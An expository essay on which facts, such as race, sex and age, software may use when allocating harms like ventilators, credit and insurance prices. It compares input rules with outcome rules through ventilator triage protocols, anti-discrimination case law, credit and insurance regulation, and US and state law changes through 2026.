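# Which facts an AI should be forbidden to use when allocating harm

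## How rules about inputs differ from rules about outcomes

An input rule forbids a decision-maker to use certain facts about a person, whatever the result, even if those facts help predict something the decision-maker cares about. Anti-discrimination statutes, insurance regulations and hospital guidelines often contain such rules. An outcome rule judges a decision process by how its results affect people or groups, and does not restrict which facts the process uses. Lawmakers wrote most rules of both kinds with human judges, doctors and underwriters in mind. Software now makes or prepares many of the same decisions, and it is less obvious what it means for software to use a fact.

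Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and uses software to rank the two patients who need it, a man of 34 and a woman of 71. Doctors have scored both on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which adds up points for failing organs, so a higher total means a sicker patient. The man scores 9 and the woman scores 7. In 2024, *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* compared six ventilator protocols that differ in which facts they use to rank patients. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score that adds age to SOFA, counting each decade of life above 18 as 2.6 SOFA points. For these two patients, five of the six protocols and the newer score give the following results.

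| Protocol | Facts that count | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | none | either, by chance |
| Ten-year age bands | age | the man of 34 |
| SOFA alone | organ failure | the woman of 71 |
| New York, 2015 | organ failure, in three bands | the woman of 71 |
| Maryland, 2021 | organ failure, plus any illness likely to kill within a year | the woman of 71, unless she has such an illness and he does not |
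| SOFA plus age | organ failure and age | the man of 34 |

The patients are the same in every row, but who gets the ventilator depends on which facts the rule uses. Actual state guidelines also varied. Of 26 that *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* reviewed in 2020, 15 recommended SOFA, and 11 listed conditions that could exclude a patient, such as metastatic cancer or severe dementia.

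A process allocates harm when someone must bear a loss or go without a benefit and the process determines who. In triage, the harm is going untreated. In a crash that a driverless car can no longer avoid, it is being hit. Pricing software determines who pays more. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of car insurers, which may charge men higher premiums because men have more accidents. Other systems determine who is refused. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) lists credit, jobs, housing assistance and unemployment benefits among the things at stake. It adds that small decisions accumulate, so a group that pays slightly more each time ends up consistently paying more.

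### Input rules and outcome rules

A protected attribute is a fact about a person that an input rule covers, such as race, sex, age or disability. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) points out that the list varies by place and domain, so housing and hiring laws may protect different attributes. A proxy is a permitted fact, or set of facts, that carries information about a protected attribute. For example, the name on a résumé can reveal gender, and so can the combination of facts in a person's browsing history (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). Because of proxies, deleting a protected attribute from the data often achieves less than it seems to.

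Researchers in fair machine learning have names for both kinds of rule. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the requirement that decisions ignore protected attributes "anti-classification", and the requirement that error rates or similar measures be equal across groups "classification parity". In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues similarly distinguish definitions that limit the effect of attributes on decisions from those that limit the effect of decisions on disparities.

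The two kinds of rule can conflict. A man is usually more likely to become violent later than a woman with a similar criminal record, so a risk score that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk, and a judge who relies on it may treat a woman too harshly. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin and other jurisdictions adopted sex-specific tools for this reason. The sex-neutral score follows an input rule against using sex, but it does badly under an outcome rule that requires equally accurate estimates for women and men. Wisconsin broke the input rule to better meet the outcome rule.

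Some laws combine rules about inputs with rules about outcomes. Since May 2025, a US health regulation has required hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funds to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as "input variables", and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. It does not require them to remove the inputs. A court voided the gender-identity parts of the wider rule in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2025) sets out what the department's civil-rights office expects and gives the example of the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin. Some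 of these devices overestimate oxygen in patients of color, who then get care late or not at all. Nobody enters the patient's race into a pulse oximeter, so preventing this harm requires a rule about outcomes rather than a ban on race as an input.

### Three senses in which a system can use a fact

An inspector can read a protocol written by people, such as New York's, and see what it does with each fact. A learned system is harder to inspect because its decision rule comes from fitting a model to data. For such systems, it helps to distinguish three things. *Use as an input* means that the system receives the protected attribute as a variable. *Influence on the output* means that changing only the protected attribute changes the decision. *Internal reliance* means that the system infers the protected attribute from other data and that its decision depends on that internal representation.

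Even careful writers conflate rules about inputs with rules about influence. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe anti-classification as a ban on explicitly using protected attributes, which concerns inputs, but their formal definition requires that any two people who differ only in those attributes get the same decision, which concerns influence. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) defines the two ideas separately. That seems better, since a system can satisfy one definition but not the other.

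An allocation procedure can require a fact as input even when that fact has no influence on a patient's chances. New York's guidelines rank patients by clinical criteria. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* explains that when those criteria no longer separate the candidates and all of them are adults, a lottery decides; youth can count only if there is a child in the pool. Software that follows this procedure needs everyone's age to tell whether a child is waiting. Yet in a pool of adults, changing a patient's recorded age from 34 to 71 would not affect their chances.

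An attribute can influence a tool's output without internal reliance. For example, an older equation for estimating kidney function gives a different estimate depending on whether the clinician selects "Black" or "non-Black". Race is visibly an input and visibly affects the output, but the equation infers nothing, and without that setting it would have no information about the patient's race. The HHS Office for Civil Rights suggests checking whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of the attribute, which would expose this sort of use.

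A model can rely on a fact that is not among its inputs. If the ventilator software receives each patient's medicines and past operations but not their age, the model might learn to estimate age from those records and rank patients by the estimate. An inspector who read the list of inputs would find nothing wrong, and neither would a test that edits the age field, because there is no age field to edit.

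In the last case, a model works out a characteristic and then depends on it. The clearest evidence that models can work out such characteristics comes from medical imaging. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 images. Sex, age and race could be predicted from the model's internal representation more accurately than the radiologists could judge them. Whether a model depends on a characteristic has to be tested separately. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the simplest (linear) trace of one patient characteristic at a time from several such models, then measured how much worse the models became at spotting ten kinds of finding. Sex was the easiest characteristic to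 predict, at 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but removing it lowered performance on the findings by less than 0.001 on the same scale. Heart failure was harder to predict, and removing it lowered performance by 0.018.

So an attribute can be easy to read from a model even when the model's answers barely depend on it. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give a reason to expect this. If a disease is more common in one group, a model that represents only signs of the disease will still let an outsider guess the group. Kim and colleagues ruled out only one form of reliance, however, because a more flexible method could still recover sex from their supposedly cleaned data. Age also looks different from sex, since it ranked near the top in Kim and colleagues' measure of dependence. Askari and Golnari (2026),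 in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased linear traces of age, race and sex together from another X-ray model. That model had called sick patients under 40 healthy more often than sick patients in the largest age group, and the erasure cut the gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points.

Testing whether a fact influenced the output means changing that fact and holding everything else fixed. This is easy when the fact is one field on a form, but changing a person's race and nothing else may not even make sense. The US Supreme Court has described its test for causation as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes. One experiment did roughly that by randomly assigning Black- or white-sounding names to résumés, and the white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks. But in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025)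 consider the objection that names, schooling and neighborhood are partly what race consists of, so no sharp line separates what to vary from what to hold fixed. They think causal tests survive this objection, provided that whoever runs one states openly which features count as part of race.

Facts that are consequences of a forbidden fact raise a related problem. Suppose that race affects schooling, schooling affects test scores, and a college admits on scores alone. If the scores are held fixed, race has no influence on the college's decision. But the college may well fail a stricter standard that Nilforoshan and colleagues discuss, counterfactual fairness, which lets the scores change as they would have if the applicant's race had been different.

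### Where a ban can bite

A rule-maker who wants a fact kept out also has to choose the stage at which to keep it out.

A rule about inputs can apply as early as data collection. If a hospital never records a patient's race, no one can feed it to the software. But then no one can easily count how the software's decisions differ by race either, so a strict ban on collection makes an outcome rule hard to enforce.

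A ban on training lets the organization hold the fact but not use it to fit the model. A ban on deciding applies later, to what the finished system receives about the person it is assessing. An organization can follow either ban while breaking the other. For example, a developer might train with an attribute present and then withhold it from the deployed system. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s to sort applicants. It was based on the files of earlier admissions, decided by people biased against women and against applicants with an immigrant background, and it reproduced their bias. Hiding an applicant's sex from the finished program would not have undone what it had learned from the old files.

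Last, a rule can forbid a system to infer the fact from other information. Of the four rules, only this one directly targets internal reliance on the fact. It is also the hardest to enforce, because a system may infer the fact without anyone intending it to, as the X-ray models do.

### Why exclude a fact at all

There are three reasons to keep a fact out of a decision. It may be irrelevant, it may be relevant but unreliably measured, or it may be barred even though it is relevant and reliably measured.

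People's objections to using a fact depend heavily on its relevance and reliability. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about a program that helps US judges with bail decisions, and asked which of its questions were fair to use. In a pilot survey, people gave relevance as a reason for their judgment in 74 percent of responses, and reliability in more than 40 percent. The researchers took both considerations from the law of evidence, along with privacy, since courts may refuse evidence from an illegal search however much it proves. The two considerations closest to discrimination did not significantly help to predict people's judgments of fairness, though discrimination might have mattered more in a different scenario. In the studies that *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021)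 reviewed, people thought race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health status.

A ban on using a fact is easy to justify when the fact is irrelevant. The bail program's questionnaire includes a question about school grades, and if grades have no bearing on whether a defendant will reoffend, dropping them won't make the program's predictions less accurate.

Unreliability is more a reason to repair an input than to forbid it. The same questionnaire includes a question about whether a hungry person has a right to steal, as a measure of criminal attitudes. Someone could consider attitudes relevant but doubt that this question measures them. SOFA has a subtler defect. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports that among 95,549 intensive-care patients, Black patients died less often than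 white patients with equivalent scores. The score therefore overstates the danger that Black patients are in, so a protocol that favors likely survivors ranks them too low. A more accurate score would remove this reason for exclusion.

A rule about inputs is hard to justify when it bars a fact that is relevant and reliable, such as age in triage. Many US states dropped age from their crisis protocols after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. Hermsen and colleagues later studied 7,660 critically ill patients in 22 Midwestern hospitals. In the ten hospitals they had set aside for checking, the organ-failure score SOFA ranked patients by risk of death little better than chance, at 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Adding age raised this to 0.62. Without age, the score overestimated deaths among patients under 40 (13 percent predicted, 5 percent actual) and underestimated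 them among patients over 80 (14 percent predicted, 31 percent actual). None of these hospitals ran out of ventilators, and 0.62 is still weak, but nobody could defend excluding age by calling it irrelevant or badly measured. The Office for Civil Rights wrote in January 2025 that age is more likely than race to have a clinical, evidence-based purpose. If software should still rank patients without knowing their ages, the reason has to be a moral or legal one that holds even when leaving age out leads to more deaths.

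## What anti-discrimination law counts as using a forbidden fact

Anti-discrimination law contains both an input rule and an outcome rule. The input rule bans direct discrimination (disparate treatment in the US), which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The outcome rule bans indirect discrimination (disparate impact in the US), which means applying a neutral-looking practice that burdens a protected group more and lacks sufficient justification. Since April 2025 the US government has been abandoning the outcome rule wherever it can, so it now matters more how much the input rule covers by itself.

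A court can easily see that a landlord who advertises for white tenants only has used race as an input. Cases are harder when the attribute appears nowhere in the decision and judges have to work out whether it mattered anyway.

### The but-for question

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that firing a man for being gay counts as firing him because of his sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US statute on discrimination at work, forbids firing people because of their sex but does not mention sexual orientation. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, imagined two employees who are both attracted to men and differ only in that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man for that attraction, he would have kept his job had he been a woman. Sex does not have to be the only cause of the firing, or even the main one. Applied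 to software, the test is whether the forbidden fact influenced the output.

Gorsuch also considered an employer who avoids learning the fact. He imagined a job application with one box to tick if the applicant is either Black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it never learns any particular applicant's race or religion, but still breaks the law because the hiring rule depends on race and religion.

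The answer to a but-for question depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, added two more employees to Gorsuch's example, a woman attracted to women and a man attracted to women. The employer would fire the gay man and the lesbian and keep the two straight employees, which looks like a rule about orientation rather than sex.

British judges had faced the same difficulty thirty years earlier in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he paid 75 pence. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that its motive was irrelevant because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

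If the judges had held everything except sex fixed, including whether each swimmer had reached pension age, sex would have made no difference, because the council charged everyone below pension age. Instead, they let pension status change with sex, as it would have in reality. The legal test can therefore be wider than a strict test of influence, and closer to counterfactual fairness, which lets the consequences of an attribute change with it. An engineer who edited a "sex" field in the pool's ticketing software and saw no change in price could not have told from this whether Mr James had a case.

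In another respect the legal test is narrower, because European and British courts require the attribute to have significantly influenced the treatment, not just to have been part of the chain of events. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes a British case in which a manager dismissed a female employee after their romantic relationship broke down. She argued that he would not have dismissed her if she had not been a woman. The tribunal attributed the dismissal to the breakup and treated her sex as background.

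### Criteria that courts treat as the attribute itself

Elisabeth Dekker applied to be an instructor at a Dutch youth training center and told the selection committee that she was pregnant. The committee thought she was the best candidate but turned her down because the center's insurer would not cover her sick pay. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that the refusal was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. This was so even though hiring her would have cost the center money and there were no male candidates.

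The US Supreme Court had reasoned the other way in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), which concerned a company sick-pay plan that excluded pregnancy. The Court found no sex discrimination because the employees who were not pregnant included many women. Congress overrode the result in 1978 by adding pregnancy to the definition of sex.

The two courts looked at different proportions. Everyone disadvantaged by a pregnancy rule is a woman, but most women are not disadvantaged by it. British courts use the first proportion. As Weerts and colleagues explain, a criterion "exactly corresponds" with an attribute if everyone it disadvantages has the attribute, even if many people with the attribute are not disadvantaged. The pool's rule meets this test because the 61-year-olds who had to pay were all men.

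The EU's court applies a looser test. It held that an employer who bans all visible signs of belief does not directly discriminate, since anyone may hold a belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs probably does directly discriminate, because some religions require a head covering. That ban also applies to people wearing large political badges, so the correspondence between the ban and religion is not exact. The court has also refused to treat country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin.

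Weerts and colleagues draw two questions about algorithms from this case law. The first is whether an input, or a combination of inputs, has the *capacity* to stand in for the attribute because it is inextricably linked to it. The second is whether the model *uses* that input in a way that leaves the person worse off. The chest X-ray models suggest that a model can have the capacity but make little use of it.

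When the linked criterion is a single field, such as pregnancy, the doctrine treats using it as using the attribute itself as an input. Using a combination of fields is closer to internal reliance. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that once took only boys and later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age reveals much about sex, but only men can meet both conditions. A learned system could find combinations like this without anyone noticing.

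It is unknown how far courts would accept such combinations as direct discrimination. They have dealt almost entirely with single criteria, and they seem to require a near-certain link to the protected trait, whereas indirect discrimination requires only a statistical tendency. A model that guesses sex well but imperfectly would probably disadvantage some men as well as women, which would put it outside the British test.

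Overall correlations can also mislead a developer who looks for criteria linked to a forbidden fact. Weerts and colleagues examined data on 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The correlation between household relationship and sex was only 0.271, on a scale where 0 means that two variables are unrelated and 1 that they are interchangeable. But two of the possible values for household relationship were "husband" and "wife", which identify a person's sex almost perfectly.

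### Proxies chosen on purpose

US law depends more on why someone picked a criterion. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he reached the ten years of service that would have made his pension rights permanent. Older workers tend to have served longer, but the Supreme Court held that age and years of service are distinct, so an employer can act on one while ignoring the other. Firing him to avoid paying the pension was not age discrimination, but it would have been if the company had used pension status as a stand-in for age.

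Under this approach, the same input can be lawful for one company and unlawful for another, depending on what their managers intended. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld a Massachusetts preference for veterans in state jobs, although over 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. To show unconstitutional discrimination, a woman who lost out had to prove that legislators adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely that they foresaw the effect and went ahead "in spite of" it.

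Intentionally choosing a proxy is best understood as indirectly using the forbidden fact as an input. A lender who refuses a neighborhood because of who lives there is using race, even if the form only has a space for the address. When a learned system makes the inference instead of the lender, there is no person's purpose to examine under US law. According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars have assumed that leaving protected attributes out of a model is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone picked the other variables in order to do harm. European law does not require intent, so *Dekker* could in principle apply to a model whose developers meant well.

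### Indirect discrimination and its justification stage

Before 1965, Duke Power, a company in North Carolina, kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. It then began to require a high-school diploma and two aptitude tests for the better jobs. At the time, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men in the state had finished high school. The company could not show that either requirement was related to doing the job well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids such requirements whatever the employer intended.

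Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer then has to prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less disparity. In Britain and the EU, the organization has to show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

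This is an outcome rule because none of these steps depends on which facts went into the decision, but it does not require equal results. For example, Weerts and colleagues describe a ride-hailing company whose face-recognition system makes more errors for some groups. The company might defend the system as the only workable way to keep passengers safe.

European law generally doesn't let an organization justify direct discrimination. The EU's court struck down sex-based insurance prices in *Test-Achats* even though sex helps to predict claims. The main exception is direct discrimination by age, which EU and British law allow an organization to justify. US employment law lets an employer require a particular sex, religion or national origin if the job truly needs it, but never a particular race.

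### When correcting an outcome means looking at the attribute

An organization cannot find or reduce a racial disparity without looking at race, and looking can itself break the input rule.

In 2003 the city of New Haven gave written and oral exams to firefighters who wanted promotion. On the captain's exam, 64 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5 percent of both Black and Hispanic candidates. The ratio of those pass rates is 0.59, well below the four-fifths that federal guidelines treat as a warning sign. Given the results and the number of vacancies, the city could not have promoted any Black candidate immediately. It threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued.

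In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled for the firefighters. Race was not an input to the exam, but the city discarded the results because they differed by race, and the Court counted that as disparate treatment. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. A large gap in pass rates was not enough, because the exams were related to the job and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

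The Court did leave employers free to consider racial effects when designing a test, before they give it. For a developer, that suggests a difference between comparing candidate models for disparities during development and overriding a finished model's results. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust hiring test scores by race or sex, or to use different cutoffs for different groups.

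*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) tightened the input rule for universities. When Harvard's admissions officers trimmed their provisional class to its final size, they used a list of four facts about each applicant: race, eligibility for financial aid, whether a parent had attended Harvard, and whether a coach had recruited them. The Court ended the use of race as a factor in its own right, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. A university can credit an applicant's courage in facing discrimination, but it cannot use essays to rebuild the system the Court struck down.

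An admissions officer may learn an applicant's race and still comply with the rule, which concerns what race contributes to the decision. Compliance is hard to test by changing only the applicant's race, because an essay about their race would have to change too.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether an organization may choose neutral criteria because of their racial effects. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top students from each middle school. The share of offers going to Asian American students fell from 73 to 54 percent. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year, with two justices dissenting. A company that picks whichever of two models produces the smaller racial disparity would be doing something similar.

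### Credit scoring

US credit law has the clearest rule on which facts a scoring model may use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. Regulation B, which implements the act, bars lenders from considering these facts in any system for judging creditworthiness.

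US credit law makes an exception for age, allowing a statistically sound scoring system to use it as a predictor as long as age does not count against anyone aged 62 or over. Such a system can therefore lower a 25-year-old's score because of age, but not a 70-year-old's.

Regulation B also names a few proxies that lenders may not use, and a violation doesn't require proof of intent. Lenders may not consider whether the telephone listing is in the applicant's name, though they may ask whether the home has a telephone. Phone companies often listed a household under the husband's name, so a missing listing was a better indicator of an applicant's sex than of their creditworthiness. Lenders also may not discount income merely because it comes from part-time work. Rules this specific are easy to check, but someone has to identify each proxy in advance, and a learned system may find proxies that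 the rules don't list.

For most loans, lenders may not even ask about race or sex. Mortgage lenders are the main exception and must collect both so that regulators can look for disparities. For other loans, anyone who wants to measure outcomes by race usually has to guess it from surnames and addresses.

For decades Regulation B also included an outcome rule, the "effects test", but it no longer does. Under that test, a practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet as well by means with a less disproportionate effect.

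### The law at the end of 2026

On April 23, 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies by executive order to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations for organizations that receive federal money. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, made similar changes, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

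Credit law followed on April 22, 2026, when the CFPB (2026), the consumer-finance bureau that writes Regulation B, published a final rule under which the credit act does not recognize disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that nobody in charge of the regulation had taken that position in nearly 50 years. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the rule, which took effect on July 21. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), neutral criteria that a lender adopts as proxies still count as intentional discrimination, and the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state law.

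The same rule made the ban on inputs stricter. Lenders could previously set up special credit programs for groups with poor access to loans, but for-profit lenders can no longer define these programs by certain protected attributes, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Both changes move credit law toward a rule about inputs alone.

The rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they will interpret the credit act themselves. In employment and housing, private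 plaintiffs can still sue under the outcome rule without federal support, because disparate impact remains in the text of Title VII and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it.

Colorado has dropped a rule on algorithmic outcomes too. From June 30, 2026, its 2024 AI act would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and in May the governor signed a replacement that removes the duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

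The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mostly leaves people with a right to information. A company must tell them when software materially influences a decision about such things as a job, a home or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. On request, it must also name the categories and sources of personal data used, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, and a company cannot defend itself by blaming the software. The disclosures could reveal that a protected attribute was an input, but not that a model had inferred it from other data.

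California has come closer to regulating what a system relies on internally. Senate Bill 947, signed on September 30, 2026, forbids employers from using an automated system to "infer an employee's protected status", according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). Protected characteristics include race, disability, genetic information, age and sexual orientation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The ban starts on July 1, 2027.

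The ban on inference does not seem to cover job applicants, because the law defines an employee as someone an employer already employs. The law also doesn't define "infer". A system that outputs a guess at each worker's ethnicity would clearly break the ban, but a court might not count a model that represents ethnicity internally while computing a performance score. For some other violations, such as firing someone based solely on the software's output, the employer has to prove compliance once a worker shows that it used an automated system. This rule doesn't apply to the ban on inference, where the evidence would be hardest for a worker to get. The penalty is $500 per violation.

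### If input rules stand alone

The main argument for dropping outcome rules is that they push organizations into breaking input rules. An employer or lender liable for disparities has a reason to watch the racial totals and adjust its decisions until the totals look safe, as New Haven did. The executive order makes this argument, and so does a lenders' trade group that is suing over a New Jersey rule. The group says the rule forces its members toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

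Supporters of the change also argue that a disparity proves little, because groups can differ in income or debt for reasons that a lender did not cause, and a score that predicts repayment accurately will reflect those differences. They add that an input rule gives lenders something definite to follow, while under an effects test a lender may not know whether its model is lawful until a court has weighed the alternatives. They also point out that the credit act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it read disparate impact into other laws. Opponents answer that a Senate committee cited *Griggs* when Congress extended the act to race in 1976.

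Opponents of the change argue that a rule against intentional discrimination needs someone who intended it, which is a particular problem with software. The CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intent, according to Venable, but a developer who fits a model to thousands of variables may never have thought about race. If the model infers race from other variables and scores people lower because of it, there may be no such evidence. The legal scholar Talia Gillis used simulated lending decisions to argue that excluding inputs does little to control what such models do. Statistics on outcomes also help expose people who intended to discriminate but were careful not to write it down.

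Suppose a lender can choose between two models that predict default equally well and don't take race as an input. One approves 50 percent of Black applicants and the other 58 percent. The effects test gives the lender a reason to look for the second model, since a plaintiff might find it first. If the law only restricted inputs, the lender would have no such reason, and a cautious lawyer might even warn against choosing the second model *because* it approves more Black applicants.

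The argument about conflict is strong for cases like New Haven's, where an organization overrides results after seeing who won. It is weaker at the design stage, which *Ricci* left open. A lender that chooses the second model still scores every applicant by the same formula, and no individual's score depends on race. Lawmakers could therefore reduce the conflict by limiting how organizations may correct disparities, while keeping liability for avoidable disparities. Abolishing that liability also removes the only general rule in US law that covers a model that relies on race when nobody intended it to.

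## Insurance: banning facts that predict claims

An insurer sets the price of cover before it knows what that cover will cost, so it has to predict each customer's claims. For car insurance, actuaries usually fit one model of how often a given kind of driver claims and another of how much each claim costs. They multiply the two predictions to get the "pure premium", and the insurer then adds its expenses and profit. If one in twenty drivers with a certain age, car and address makes a claim each year, and the average claim is £8,000, the pure premium is £400.

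Insurers tend to consider a price fair if it matches the customer's risk. On this view, charging everyone the same price is unfair because low-risk customers subsidize high-risk ones. Statutes in most US states similarly forbid "unfairly discriminatory" insurance rates, which regulators have mostly taken to mean price differences that expected costs do not justify.

Competition pushes insurers the same way. Suppose women cost an insurer £400 a year on average and men £600, and it charges everyone £500. A rival can attract the women by charging them £420, leaving the first insurer with men who cost more than they pay. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) describes risk-based pricing as essential to insurers' solvency. Courts in the US and Europe have still rejected accurate statistics as a defense for pricing by sex.

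### Manhart and the pension surcharge

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. It calculated from its figures that the women would live a few years longer on average, so their pensions would cost more. It therefore deducted 14.84 percent more from women's pay for pension contributions than from the pay of comparable men. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) that this violated Title VII, the employment statute later at issue in *Bostock*.

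The Court accepted that women as a class outlive men. But Title VII protects "any individual", and many of the department's women would die sooner than the average man. Such a woman would have taken home less pay throughout her career and received nothing extra in retirement. The majority compared her to a tall woman applying for a job that requires height, whom an employer can't reject just because most women are shorter.

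Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out a weakness in the comparison in a separate opinion. An employer can measure an applicant's height, but it cannot predict when she will die. Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting, thought that when nobody can assess the individual, a reliable fact about the group is the best information available. *Sex Stereotyping and Statistics* adds that assuming women will live long does not stigmatize them.

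The majority replied that employers often have to predict things they cannot test, and that Title VII limits which facts they may use to do so. It also observed that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy by race. The second reply seems better because it applies even if no individual test exists. Anyone who defends sex-based tables purely because they are accurate would have to accept accurate race-based tables too.

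The department also argued that it had priced longevity rather than sex. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted that sex was the only fact about an employee used to calculate the 14.84 percent, although many other things affect how long people live. It also did not matter that men would now subsidize women. Better risks subsidize poorer ones in any group scheme. Healthy members pay for the sick, and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. Congress had decided that employers could not avoid such a subsidy by sorting people by sex, and Title VII does not allow employers to defend unequal treatment by showing that equal treatment costs more.

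The ruling was narrower than this reasoning might suggest. The Court refused to order refunds, partly because pension funds had relied on the old tables. It also said that an employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree use the money to buy a pension on the open market. Insurers used sex-based tables, so a woman would get a smaller monthly payment for the same sum. Burger found this anomalous. In 1983 the Court held that employers' own plans could not pay women less each month either, but Title VII still does not govern insurance that people buy for themselves.

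### Test-Achats and the unisex rule

In 2004 the EU adopted a directive on equal treatment of men and women in buying goods and services. One paragraph required insurers to stop letting sex affect individual premiums and benefits. The next allowed member states to permit "proportionate differences" where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Lima Rego (2015), in *Insurance Segmentation as Unfair Discrimination*, explains that this exemption was a compromise. The European Commission had proposed a ban with a transition of up to six years, but the ban needed unanimous agreement from the member states and did not get it.

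Belgium used the exemption for life insurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and the case went to the European Court of Justice. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the court struck down the exemption with effect from December 21, 2012.

The Council of the EU, which had adopted the directive, argued that charging men and women different prices was not discrimination, because they present different risks and so are not in comparable situations. The European Court of Justice answered that whether situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law. This directive aimed at unisex prices, and its preamble treated men and women as comparable. An exemption with no end date worked against that aim, so the court found it incompatible with the equality guarantees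 in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The exemption already required accurate statistics, so accuracy could not save it, and the court did not need to assess the quality of the data. Lima Rego points out that the court also never decided whether pricing by sex in itself violates fundamental rights, and wonders whether it would have upheld a directive that treated men and women as differently situated from the start.

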